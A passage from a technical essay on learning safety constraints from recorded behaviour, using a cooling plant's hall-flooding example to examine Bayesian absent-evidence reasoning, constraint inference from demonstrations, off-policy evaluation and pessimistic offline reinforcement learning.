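The plant's log belongs to the last case. Flooding the hall would not have helped in any of its 10,000 alarms, so the absence of flooding is almost no evidence of a rule against it. Even if operators with no such rule flooded the hall by mistake once in 100,000 alarms, 10,000 alarms without a flooding would raise the probability of a rule only from 0.20 to 0.22.

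Stephens (2011) explains in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the evidence was more likely to turn up with the hypothesis true than with it false. A lack of bear tracks around a cabin suggests that no bear has visited, but not if nobody looked for tracks or someone covers them up. At the plant, the hypothesis is that operators were free to flood, and the evidence would be a recorded flooding. If no occasion for flooding arose, the log would contain no flooding whether or not operators were free to flood.

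People seem to reason like this without training. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) describes two experiments in which participants judged whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a pattern. Their judgments fitted a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence is stronger evidence the less it was expected. An envelope that only counts how often each action occurs cannot take expectation into account, because the count is zero whether operators had 100 reasons to flood or none.

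More sophisticated learners can make the mistake too. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed a learning program in a simulated world where agents gather apples and clean a river. The learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules, and judged which of 68 candidate rules were in force. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real rules, but only 32 percent of the rules it had accepted were real. Among the false ones was a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 percent polluted. The river never got that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it, so they had no chance to obey or break such a ban. More watching made the problem worse. A quarter of the way through, 47 percent of the accepted rules had been real. (Another cause was that the learner judged each rule separately, so evidence for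 one rule also counted toward others that overlapped with it.)

### What the calculation assumes

The 98 percent figure assumes that operators knew they could flood the hall. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that none of them knew, because their training never mentioned the flood valves. The probability that free operators would leave no flooding in the log is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.30, and the probability of a rule after 100 occasions falls from 0.98 to 0.45. Further occasions barely change it, since operators who don't know about the valves won't use them however many chances they get. If instead a random 30 percent of operators were ignorant on each occasion, the probability of a rule would be 0.90, so ignorance weakens the inference much more when all the operators share it.

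Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on grids containing lava, most errors about the options made no difference to the robot's performance, but a few were disastrous. In one case, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumed a set of options in which that route was the worst, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

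Another assumption is that operators with no rule against flooding the hall would have flooded it on 5 percent of occasions. If the rate were 0.1 percent, 100 occasions without a flooding would raise the probability of a rule only to 0.22. The engineer can't estimate the true rate from the log, which contains no floodings, and has to get it from elsewhere, perhaps from interviews or from plants known to have no rule.

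*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) in effect sets this rate close to 1. It assumes that the demonstrators' objective is known and that they choose nearly the best route the constraints allow. Any substantially better route that a demonstrator passed up must then break some unknown constraint. If plant operators optimized this well, a single passed-up chance to flood would prove that a rule forbade it.

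Even under this strong assumption, demonstrations may not identify the constraint. Chou and colleagues give the example of a grid of 25 squares, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations show that the squares they cross are safe, which leaves 256 sets. Taking into account the shorter routes that the demonstrators avoided leaves three. No further demonstration could distinguish between these three, because no shorter route passes through just one of the two squares still in doubt. Chou and colleagues also prove that if a system can move at most a distance d in one step, demonstrations can establish that a state is forbidden only if it lies within d of the edge of the forbidden region. A route that goes deeper also passes through forbidden states nearer the edge, and these are enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided it.

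A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), notes that infinitely many constraints are often consistent with the same demonstration. Its method gives each possible constraint a starting probability, removes the constraints that the demonstrations contradict and rescales the remaining probabilities. With no demonstrations, the starting probabilities stay the same, just as the engineer's 0.2 does.

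### Carrying a rule into an emergency

Ordinary records can provide evidence about emergencies if the same rules hold in both. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people learn social norms by making a similar assumption, that desires differ from person to person but everyone in a given setting is subject to the same norms. This lets an observer combine evidence from several people. In the paper's experiment, participants thought a norm against littering less likely to exist after seeing someone litter, and more likely again after seeing a bystander object. The objection is direct evidence of a norm, unlike clean streets. An engineer at the plant might therefore learn more from one reprimand for touching the flood valves than from years of logs without a flooding.

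Tan and Ong's norms are shared between people in one setting. Applying a rule from routine operation to an emergency also assumes that the rule is shared between situations, which is a stronger assumption. Suppose the 100 occasions were small fires that flooding would have put out, and the engineer is now 98 percent sure that a rule forbids flooding during small fires. If the same rule certainly covers a double pump failure, the engineer can be 98 percent sure that flooding is forbidden then too. If there is only an even chance that it does, and the engineer would otherwise put the probability of a prohibition at 0.2, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.59.

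The log cannot show which figure is right. If operators could always put out a small fire with extinguishers, "never flood the hall" and "never flood the hall while there is another way to save it" fit the log equally well. The two rules differ only on nights like that of the double failure. The second version fits the rule's purpose better, since a ban meant to protect the machinery makes no sense when the alternative is to let it burn. An algorithm given only situations and actions has no access to that purpose.

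### Why the record cannot give the value of an untried action

Finding out that no rule forbids flooding would still not show how well it works. Statisticians approach that question through off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would have done. A standard method, importance weighting, averages the recorded rewards after giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often:

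estimate = (1/N) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here record i has a situation sᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ, and π gives each policy's probability of taking that action. Suppose the plant's managers want to evaluate a policy that reduces load half the time and switches pumps half the time. Each load reduction gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each pump switch gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both actions have a reward of −1, and the weighted average is correctly −1.

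Suppose the new policy floods the hall in every alarm. It never takes either of the recorded actions, so every weight is zero and the estimate is 0. The true value in an ordinary alarm is −100, but 0 is higher than the −1 for the routine responses, so a controller that relied on the estimate would flood the hall every time. If the plant instead scored a burned hall as 0 and a night without losses as 10,000, the estimate would still be 0, and flooding would look as bad as a fire. How good flooding looks therefore depends only on where the plant put the zero of its scale.

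Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate leaves out exactly the new policy's expected reward from actions the old one never took, and that an algorithm choosing between policies by this estimate can pick a bad one even with unlimited data. With rewards between −1 and 0, it may choose a policy with an expected reward of −0.7 over one with −0.1 if the worse policy takes unrecorded actions 60 percent of the time. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, separate the error into bias from missing actions and random variation, and only the random variation shrinks as the record grows.

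The method is therefore unbiased only if, in every situation, the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one might take. Researchers call this condition overlap or positivity. Barely meeting it is not much better than failing it. If operators had flooded the hall in one alarm out of 10,000, that single outcome would get a weight of 10,000 and determine the estimate.

Some gaps in a record may be filled if it runs longer. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) distinguishes combinations of patient and treatment that are missing by chance, as can easily happen in a small sample, from those that could not have occurred. A double pump failure is missing from the plant's log by chance, and a longer log might include one, but flooding during an ordinary alarm will stay missing as long as operators have no reason to try it.

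Safety rules themselves create lasting gaps in the record. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the example of clinical guidelines that rule out certain treatments for certain patients, so hospital records cannot show how those treatments would have worked for them. Similarly, if a learned envelope blocked flooding at the plant, no later log would include flooding, and an envelope trained on those logs would appear to confirm the old one.

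### Filling the gap with assumptions

One response is to consider only actions that the record covers. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can never choose the best action if that action is unrecorded, even when the record contains many similar actions in similar situations. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) similarly criticizes medical studies that exclude patients their data do not cover. Excluding these patients changes the question being studied and leaves doctors with no guidance about them.

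Stating a range is more informative. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into the part that the record can determine and the part that it can't, and then bounds the second. The weakest assumption is that the best and worst possible outcomes are known. At the plant, this assumption puts the value of flooding between −10,000 and 0. Such a wide range is useless in an ordinary alarm, where reducing load reliably yields −1. But on the night of the double failure, reducing load yields −10,000, so flooding can't be worse. A wide range can therefore justify a new action, provided that the system detects that its usual response will fail.

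Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that an action's average outcome changes gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose a similar plant once flooded its hall at 60 degrees and lost 100, and engineers are confident that each degree changes the loss by at most 5. At 80 degrees the loss must then lie between 0 and 200. If the limit were 500 per degree, the range would again be 0 to 10,000. Both the limit and the choice of temperature as the measure of similarity have to come from knowledge of the plant. The method also needs at least one past flooding.

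Other methods rely on structure that the new action shares with recorded ones. Tang and colleagues, for example, add up separate treatment effects, which assumes that the treatments don't interfere with each other too strongly. Tamano uses earlier situations. Doctors may never give a drug to patients in a certain condition, but some patients who looked the same a week earlier may have received it after their conditions diverged. The method compares patients by their condition a week earlier and also uses a model that predicts outcomes. It assumes that, among patients who received the same drug and were in the same condition a week earlier, the model's error doesn't depend on their current condition. This can help when an action is missing from some situations, but not when nobody has ever taken it.

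A physical model may be the best option for an action with no history. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) proposes using statistics for the people a study covers and simulation for those it doesn't. Similarly, the plant's log could supply the rate at which the machinery heats up, and a physical model could predict the effect of the water. Ten tonnes of water warming from 20 to 60 degrees absorb about 1.7 billion joules, which is the heat given off in 28 minutes by machinery producing one megawatt of heat. The calculation assumes that the valves will open, that the water will reach the hot parts and that nothing else in the hall will react badly to the water.

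## Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Constraint inference produces a list of what to forbid, and many different lists fit the same demonstrations. A list that bans everything no demonstrator did will always fit. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution, and most algorithms in the field include some way to avoid it. Whether premise 1 (that a learned envelope treats what lies outside the record as unsafe) holds for an algorithm depends mostly on the method it uses to avoid this solution, and on whether that method still works when the demonstrations are all alike.

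### The constraint that best explains the demonstrations

Much later work builds on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm starts with a known reward and a model of the environment that has no constraints in it. It assumes that demonstrators usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones, with probability

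Pr(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where ξ is a route, R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route that nobody took removes a term from Z, which makes the demonstrated routes more probable. The algorithm therefore looks for the constraint that eliminates the most probability without eliminating any demonstration. It adds constraints one at a time, and each covers a single state, action or feature (a measured property of a step). After each addition it computes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the demonstrated routes depart from the predicted ones. It stops when the next constraint would reduce this by no more than a set threshold.

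As an example, a robot moves on a grid with four rows and three columns. It starts at the left end of row 2 and has to reach the right end of the same row. It can change rows only in the outer columns, so it must cross the middle column in one of the four rows. Each move adds 1 to the length of a route, and we can ignore routes that double back.

| Crossing | Reward | e^R | Probability with no constraint | Probability once row 2 is closed |
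|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.105 | 0.468 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 0.1353 | 0.776 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.105 | 0.468 |
| Row 4 | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.014 | 0.063 |

Suppose half the demonstrations cross in row 1 and half in row 3. Closing row 2 eliminates far more probability than closing row 4, so the algorithm closes row 2, and the divergence falls from 1.56 to 0.07. Closing row 4 as well would remove the remaining 0.07, but that is less than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their experiments. The algorithm therefore stops and leaves row 4 open, although no demonstration crosses there.

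Now suppose that every demonstration crosses in row 1. After the algorithm closes row 2, the divergence is still 0.76. Closing row 3 reduces it by 0.63, and closing row 4 removes the remaining 0.13. Both reductions exceed the threshold, so the algorithm forbids every crossing that the demonstrators did not use. A thousand demonstrations in row 1 would give the same result as one, because the divergence depends only on each route's share of the demonstrations.

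Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that an algorithm that could forbid any combination of states and actions would always forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. Their algorithm avoids this by adding small constraints and stopping early, which works if the demonstrations are varied enough.

At the cooling plant, the algorithm would not ban flooding. With rewards of −1 for each routine response and −100 for flooding, the formula gives flooding a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in an ordinary alarm, so a ban would improve the fit by a negligible amount. As in the Bayesian calculation, an unattractive action is expected to be absent. The result could change if the log also included small fires that flooding would have put out with little penalty. The algorithm might then account for the absence of flooding by adding an action constraint, which would apply in every situation, including a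 double pump failure.

In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and the robot had almost no reason to make that move. Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. It located the obstacle but also forbade three clear patches of floor. In the simulation, such false constraints were more common when demonstrations were few or the threshold was low.

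### A policy player against a constraint player

Kim and colleagues set up constraint inference as a game between two programs. The policy player looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint. The constraint player compares that policy with the expert's behavior and picks the constraint that penalizes the policy most relative to the expert. The policy player then finds the best policy under the new constraint, and so on. In symbols, the game is

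max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π is expected to collect, r is the known reward, c is the cost that the constraint assigns to each step, λ is its weight and π_E is the expert's policy. If the true constraint is among the candidates, the game produces a policy that earns at least as much as the expert. That policy also breaks the true constraint no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks as the rounds continue.

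Constraint inference is meant to forbid profitable behavior that the expert passed up. Kim and colleagues explain why data from a single task can produce a much broader constraint. Programmers commonly give the policy player a bonus for randomness, so it has some chance of visiting every state it can reach, while the expert visits only a few. The constraint player gains by penalizing all the other states, whether or not they offered any reward. The resulting constraint forbids whatever the expert did not do, rather than only behavior that breaks the true constraint. This does no harm on the original task, since the expert's own route stays open, but it starts to matter when the robot has a different goal.

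One remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. Each task has its own reward and its own policy player, but one constraint player sets a single constraint for all of them. If a region that one expert did not visit lies on another expert's route, the constraint player cannot forbid it without penalizing the second expert.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged "ant" robot in a maze. The robot could walk through walls at a penalty of one per step, and the algorithm had to infer the walls from demonstrations. In each of ten tasks, the robot had to get from a starting point on the left to a cell in the right-hand column. With demonstrations of one task, the algorithm learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed, probably because each network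 had already learned walls in the places its own expert didn't visit. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real maze.

This is direct evidence for premise 1 when demonstrations come from one task, and also evidence that more varied tasks can solve the problem. But the test conditions were favorable, because all ten tasks were journeys through the same maze to the same column, and the robot was scored on the tasks that had supplied the demonstrations. The plant's log contains 10,000 alarms but is still much closer to the single-task case. Records of maintenance, start-ups and drills might add the missing variety, particularly if some of them involve opening the flood valves.

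Recovering the constraint exactly takes a great deal of variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy has to be optimal for its own task, the constraint has to be what stops it from earning more, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. A grid of 25 squares with eight possible moves would need 200 such policies. They consider this too strong a goal for realistic problems and offer a statistical guarantee instead. The number of demonstrated tasks it requires grows in proportion to

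log(|F| / δ) × (2T)² / ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, T is the number of steps in a task and ε is the tolerated error. With enough tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint will on average do nearly as well as the experts on new tasks, provided that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones.

A new kind of emergency may not come from that distribution. Even if it does, it may be too rare to have much effect on the average. If a double pump failure accounts for one alarm in 10,000, and rewards are rescaled so that a burned hall counts as −1, blocking the correct flooding lowers the reward by 0.99 in that one alarm, or by about 0.0001 per alarm on average. Reducing ε to that level would, by the formula, take hundreds of millions of demonstrated tasks, even for single-step tasks.

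Asking for informative demonstrations is more efficient than waiting for them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that repeatedly chooses start and goal positions so that the next demonstration will reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Engineers at the plant could similarly ask operators to work through a double pump failure on a simulator, though someone would have to think of that failure first. Data quality matters even more because engineers can carry errors in a learned constraint into other systems. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for example, uses the multi-task game to build a runtime filter.

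### Fences around demonstrated behavior

Some methods start from the region that the demonstrations cover and make no attempt to work out what the demonstrators were avoiding. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe each demonstrated policy by the expected totals of certain measured features, with later steps counting for less. They assume that the true constraints are upper limits on weighted sums of these totals. If two policies respect such a limit, every mixture of them does too. The method therefore permits exactly those policies π whose totals f(π) are a mixture of the demonstrated ones:

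f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + λ₂f(π₂) + … + λₖf(πₖ)

where the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. Geometrically, the permitted set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape that a tight wrapping around the points would enclose. As long as the demonstrations are safe, every policy in the hull is safe, even if the demonstrators were poor at their tasks and nobody knows what rewards they were pursuing.

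Such a set can include policies nobody has run. If operators at the plant have run policies that use 200 and 500 tonnes of cooling water a month, a policy that uses 350 may be inside. In one of Lindner and colleagues' illustrations, a car learns limits from drivers turning left and right, and then drives straight ahead within them. But if the number of floodings is one of the features, a policy that floods the hall once in 10,000 alarms is outside the set, because every demonstrated policy scores zero on that feature and so does every mixture of them. If engineers instead measured consequences such as the hall's temperature, that policy might fall inside, though the guarantee would then require that the true constraint depend only on those consequences.

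Lindner and colleagues also prove that no method could use the same information to permit more than the hull does and still guarantee safety. For any policy outside the hull, there are some rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal but that policy is unsafe. Guaranteeing safety from these demonstrations therefore requires rejecting flooding. I think this is the best argument for an envelope that behaves as premise 1 describes.

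The guarantee, however, assumes that the environment responds to actions as it did during the demonstrations, and two failed pumps violate that assumption. On the night of the double failure, reducing load is inside the hull but doesn't stop the hall from burning. Kim and colleagues object that a system limited to combinations of past behavior may do extremely badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that the loss from this restriction disappears as demonstrations accumulate, but only for new rewards drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrators'.

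*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a way to learn constraints that engineers can read. A one-class decision tree is trained only on examples of acceptable behavior. It finds clusters in the values of each feature and splits the space between them, leaving a set of boxes around the data. In the paper's example, an expert travels around an obstacle from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9), and the tree produces two boxes that together form an L. One covers x from 0.1 to 0.7 and y from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other covers x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y from 0.1 to 0.9. Six rules forbid everything outside the boxes.

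Baert and colleagues cite the convexity argument to support their method, reasoning that combining convex boxes gives a convex region. This is wrong because the two boxes form an L, which is not convex. The point halfway between the expert's start and goal, (0.5, 0.5), lies outside both boxes. The safety guarantee for mixtures therefore does not apply to the tree.

To simplify the rules, they train an agent under them and count how often it breaks each one. They keep the rules that the agent breaks in pursuit of reward and delete those it rarely breaks, reasoning that the expert had no need to avoid places that offer no reward. In the example, only one of the six rules survives, a ban on points with x between 0.1 and 0.7 and y above 0.3. At the plant, this pruning would probably delete even a genuine rule against flooding, because an agent that trains on ordinary alarms gains nothing by flooding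 the hall.

Baert and colleagues also moved constraints between tasks and found that they transferred poorly, even though both tasks had the same kind of hazard. Simulated robots had to avoid hazards while either driving to a goal or pushing a box there. The simpler robot scored 13.9 on driving with constraints learned from driving demonstrations, but only 0.5 with constraints learned from pushing demonstrations. The driving constraints were too loose for pushing and roughly doubled the penalty for contact with hazards, from 26.2 to 54.5. Some of the damage may come from poor demonstrations, since even a robot that knew the true constraints was bad at pushing.

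### Leaving unvisited regions open or undecided

Many researchers would reply that premise 1 describes constraint inference done badly. Liu and colleagues list methods that look for the minimal constraint, the smallest set of forbidden state-action pairs that explains the demonstrations. If everybody walks around the middle of a room, a barrier across the middle is enough to explain the detour, so a minimal constraint adds no barriers along the sides. Unvisited regions stay open unless the demonstrators accepted a worse result, such as a longer route, to avoid them.

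Chou and colleagues label a grid square unsafe only when the demonstrations guarantee it. For each square, their program checks whether any pattern of forbidden squares that leaves it safe fits the demonstrations. If none does, the square must be unsafe. Squares that demonstrators crossed are safe, and the rest are undecided. In their experiments, the area guaranteed to be unsafe was usually much smaller than the real unsafe area. They can fill in the undecided squares by assuming that neighboring squares tend to be alike, which improved accuracy but gave up the guarantee.

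The outcome in an emergency then depends on how the engineers treat undecided actions. The envelope allows flooding if it blocks only actions that are certainly unsafe, but blocks flooding if it permits only actions that are certainly safe. Both envelopes can be built from the same demonstrations and inferences, so premise 1 can be true of one and false of the other.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines which constraints are consistent with an optimal expert. Any action the expert takes must carry the expert's usual expected cost. If the expert avoids an action that would earn more, that action must carry a higher cost, by the same logic that Chou and colleagues apply to passed-up routes. If the avoided action would earn no more, it must not carry a higher cost. Flooding the hall in an ordinary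 alarm would earn no more, so its absence from the log is no reason to ban it. The theory gives no such answer for a double pump failure, because it assumes that the expert's choice is known in every state, and the log contains no choice for that one.

In situations that the record covers, the condition on higher-earning actions leads the algorithm to reject improvements that experts overlooked. Suppose that on cold nights operators could have ended an ordinary alarm by opening the hall's doors, at a loss of 0.5 instead of 1, but nobody thought of it. An algorithm that assumes the operators acted optimally must conclude that opening the doors is unsafe, because they would otherwise have chosen the smaller loss. Flooding stays permitted because it is worse than the routine responses. This problem differs from the usual complaint against learned envelopes, which is that they ignore an action's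 merit.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a model of a robot's movements on safe demonstrations. They then use the model to generate similar behavior that would earn more reward, and label it infeasible on the assumption that the expert would have chosen it if it were allowed. The method therefore needs no examples of real violations. In simulations, it recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods that also learn from fixed records. But if the expert missed a harmless improvement, the method will label that infeasible too. It generates no labels far from the demonstrations, so what it permits there depends on how the trained network extrapolates.

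### Bans and penalties

An algorithm can represent what experts avoided as a ban or as a penalty, and the choice matters most when circumstances change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shortcut earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A ban on the shortcut would explain this, and so would a penalty of 2, which reduces the shortcut's value to 8. If the detour earns only 7 in a new environment, an agent with the penalty takes the shortcut, while an agent with the ban keeps to the detour.

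Yue and colleagues analyze this trade-off. In their bounds, learning a penalty takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, by a factor of 100 if each step counts for 90 percent of the one before. However, changes in the rewards or the environment can cancel a penalty, whereas a learned constraint keeps protecting the critical regions that the old and new environments share. Both papers count this persistence as an advantage, and it is one when the constraint is a genuine safety limit. At the plant, it could be disastrous. A learned penalty of 200 would raise the loss from flooding from 100 to 300, still far less than the 10,000 lost in a fire, but a learned ban would forbid flooding however large the loss from a fire.

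Papadopoulos and Vouros compared several methods on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 demonstrations of each task by people who broke no constraints. Their results for VICRL, a method that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints, show how much performance can vary between tasks:

| Task | Violations with no constraint | Violations with VICRL | Reward with VICRL | Human reward |
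|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling inside a boundary | 392.2 | 5.5 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 49.2 | 63.0 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Pushing a box | 245.4 | 55.8 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

VICRL worked very well on the first task and was too permissive on the second. On the other two, it prevented most violations but also, in effect, kept the robot from doing its job. The comparison with the unconstrained figures is approximate because they come from a different learning algorithm. An engineer who saw only the first result could not have predicted the failure on the third task.

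SafeQIL, the algorithm that Papadopoulos and Vouros propose, penalizes unfamiliar states instead of inferring a constraint. In states that look unlike the demonstrated ones, it replaces the task's reward with a penalty for unfamiliarity and holds the value of every action down toward the value of a comparable demonstrated step. It reduced violations by between 30 and 92 percent, although its reward was negative on the two hardest tasks. During a double pump failure, every action starts from an unfamiliar state, so flooding would be at no special disadvantage. But a flooded hall and a burned hall may look equally unfamiliar, in which case little would lead the algorithm to choose flooding.

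### Premise 1 for each algorithm

| Algorithm | Does it treat what lies outside the record as unsafe? |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood inference | Not if the demonstrations are varied, but it can ban everything untaken if they are all alike |
| Constraint-learning game, one task | Yes, as a strong tendency |
| Constraint-learning game, many tasks | Much less, for tasks like those in the data |
| Convex hull of demonstrations | Yes, by design, for anything that no mixture of demonstrations matches |
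| One-class decision tree | Yes before pruning; afterward, mainly where a reward-seeking agent tried to go |
| Guaranteed unsafe set | No, it leaves most unvisited regions undecided |
| Model-generated violations | Only nearby behavior that would have earned more; elsewhere it depends on the network |
| SafeQIL | Partly, since it marks down unfamiliar states whatever the action |

Premise 1 is therefore false of constraint inference in general, though it is true of the convex hull and nearly true of any method that learns from one narrow task. The other methods permit actions about which the record contains no evidence. Most of them would let operators flood the hall during a double pump failure, and for the same reason would let a faulty controller flood it during normal operation.

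## Offline reinforcement learning that marks down unseen actions

Without precautions, offline reinforcement learning can produce the kind of faulty controller that floods the hall during normal operation. The algorithm has to assign a value to every action it might choose, including actions missing from the record, and then chooses the one with the highest value. Most methods guard against the resulting mistakes with pessimism, which means they value an uncertain action at or near the worst outcome consistent with the record. Pessimism corrects a real fault, even though it looks like premise 1 written as a formula.

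### How maximizing picks out errors

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates the value of taking action a in situation s by repeatedly applying the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over every action available in s′, including actions nobody has taken there. A neural network usually estimates the values, including those of unrecorded actions. Researchers call the error in its estimates for unrecorded actions extrapolation error.

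Suppose the plant's controller can choose among 100 unrecorded valve settings. Each would really lose 1, and the network's estimates have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about +0.25, which is impossible at a plant where no reward exceeds 0. The controller therefore picks the setting with the largest overestimate. The rule then passes the excess of 1.25 back to the previous situation, where another maximization adds to it. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.95, the overestimate grows toward 1.25 / (1 − 0.95) = 25. A controller that could experiment would try the setting, lose 1 and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it, so the error remains.

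Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in simulation in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They marked out the region containing about 95 percent of the actions that a policy trained only to imitate the recorded behavior would take. After training, the imitator went outside this region 6.8 percent of the time. Two methods that also used value estimates, but had no explicit pessimism, went outside it 16.8 and 31.3 percent of the time. The actions outside the region tended to have higher estimated values than those inside, as would be expected if the learners favored actions whose values they had overestimated.

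The same fault has appeared in medical data. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, an infection that damages the organs. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the recorded treatments had poor outcomes, and there were no records of very sick patients who went untreated. The algorithm therefore estimated that an action doctors rarely or never took might work better. An envelope that blocked this unprecedented action would have been right.

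### Four forms of pessimism

The bluntest remedy is to choose only among supported actions:

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those with Pr(a | s) > ε

The same restriction applies to the maximum in the Q-learning rule, which keeps errors about unsupported actions out of the calculation. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a well-known version, divides each action's share of the record by the share of the most common action and excludes actions whose ratio falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would exclude even pump switching at the plant, because 0.1/0.9 is about 0.11. It also excludes flooding, whatever its estimated value, so this method amounts to a strict envelope.

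Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) copies the old policy wherever the record is thin. Its designers choose a minimum count m. If the record contains a situation-action pair fewer than m times, then

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s)

and the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least m examples. If m is large enough, the new policy is very probably no worse than the old one, apart from a small error.

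If m is 100 at the plant, flooding in an ordinary alarm has a count of 0 and an old probability of 0, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 0. Reducing load and switching pumps both have enough examples, so SPIBB always picks whichever has done better. If operators had also opened the hall's doors in 20 of the 10,000 alarms, SPIBB would keep opening them 0.2 percent of the time, regardless of how those 20 alarms ended.

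If the record describes the pumps and load controls, every count is 0 on the night of the double failure, and SPIBB copies the old policy entirely. The outcome then depends on where the old policy comes from. If copying it means handing control to the operators, they can save the hall by flooding it. If engineers estimated the policy from the log, they have no recorded choices for this situation and may well substitute the overall shares, which are 0.9 for reducing load, 0.1 for switching pumps and 0 for flooding. SPIBB would then never flood the hall, and the hall could be lost.

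Conservative Q-learning forbids nothing. It adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded)]

The sum runs over all the actions in a recorded situation, and its logarithm is close to the highest value among them. Training therefore lowers the value of whichever action looks best and raises the value of the one that somebody took. If an unseen action has an inflated value, training lowers it, and there are no recorded examples to raise it again. The number α sets the strength of this effect. The average covers only recorded situations, so training never directly applies the penalty to a double pump failure. The value of flooding on that night depends on how the network generalizes from ordinary alarms.

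Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + expected later value − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ must be large enough that the true value very probably lies within Γ of the unpenalized estimate. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

Suppose the plant uses a penalty of 10,000/√N and gives actions without examples the worst possible value, −10,000. In an ordinary alarm, reducing load has 9,000 examples and scores −1 − 105 = −106. Switching pumps has 1,000 and scores −1 − 316 = −317. Flooding has none and scores −10,000, so the controller correctly reduces load. On the night of the double failure, all three actions lack examples and score −10,000, so pure pessimism gives the controller no basis for choosing among them. If the record describes the situation only as "overheating alarm", the scores are the same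 as in an ordinary alarm, and the controller reduces load instead of flooding the burning hall.

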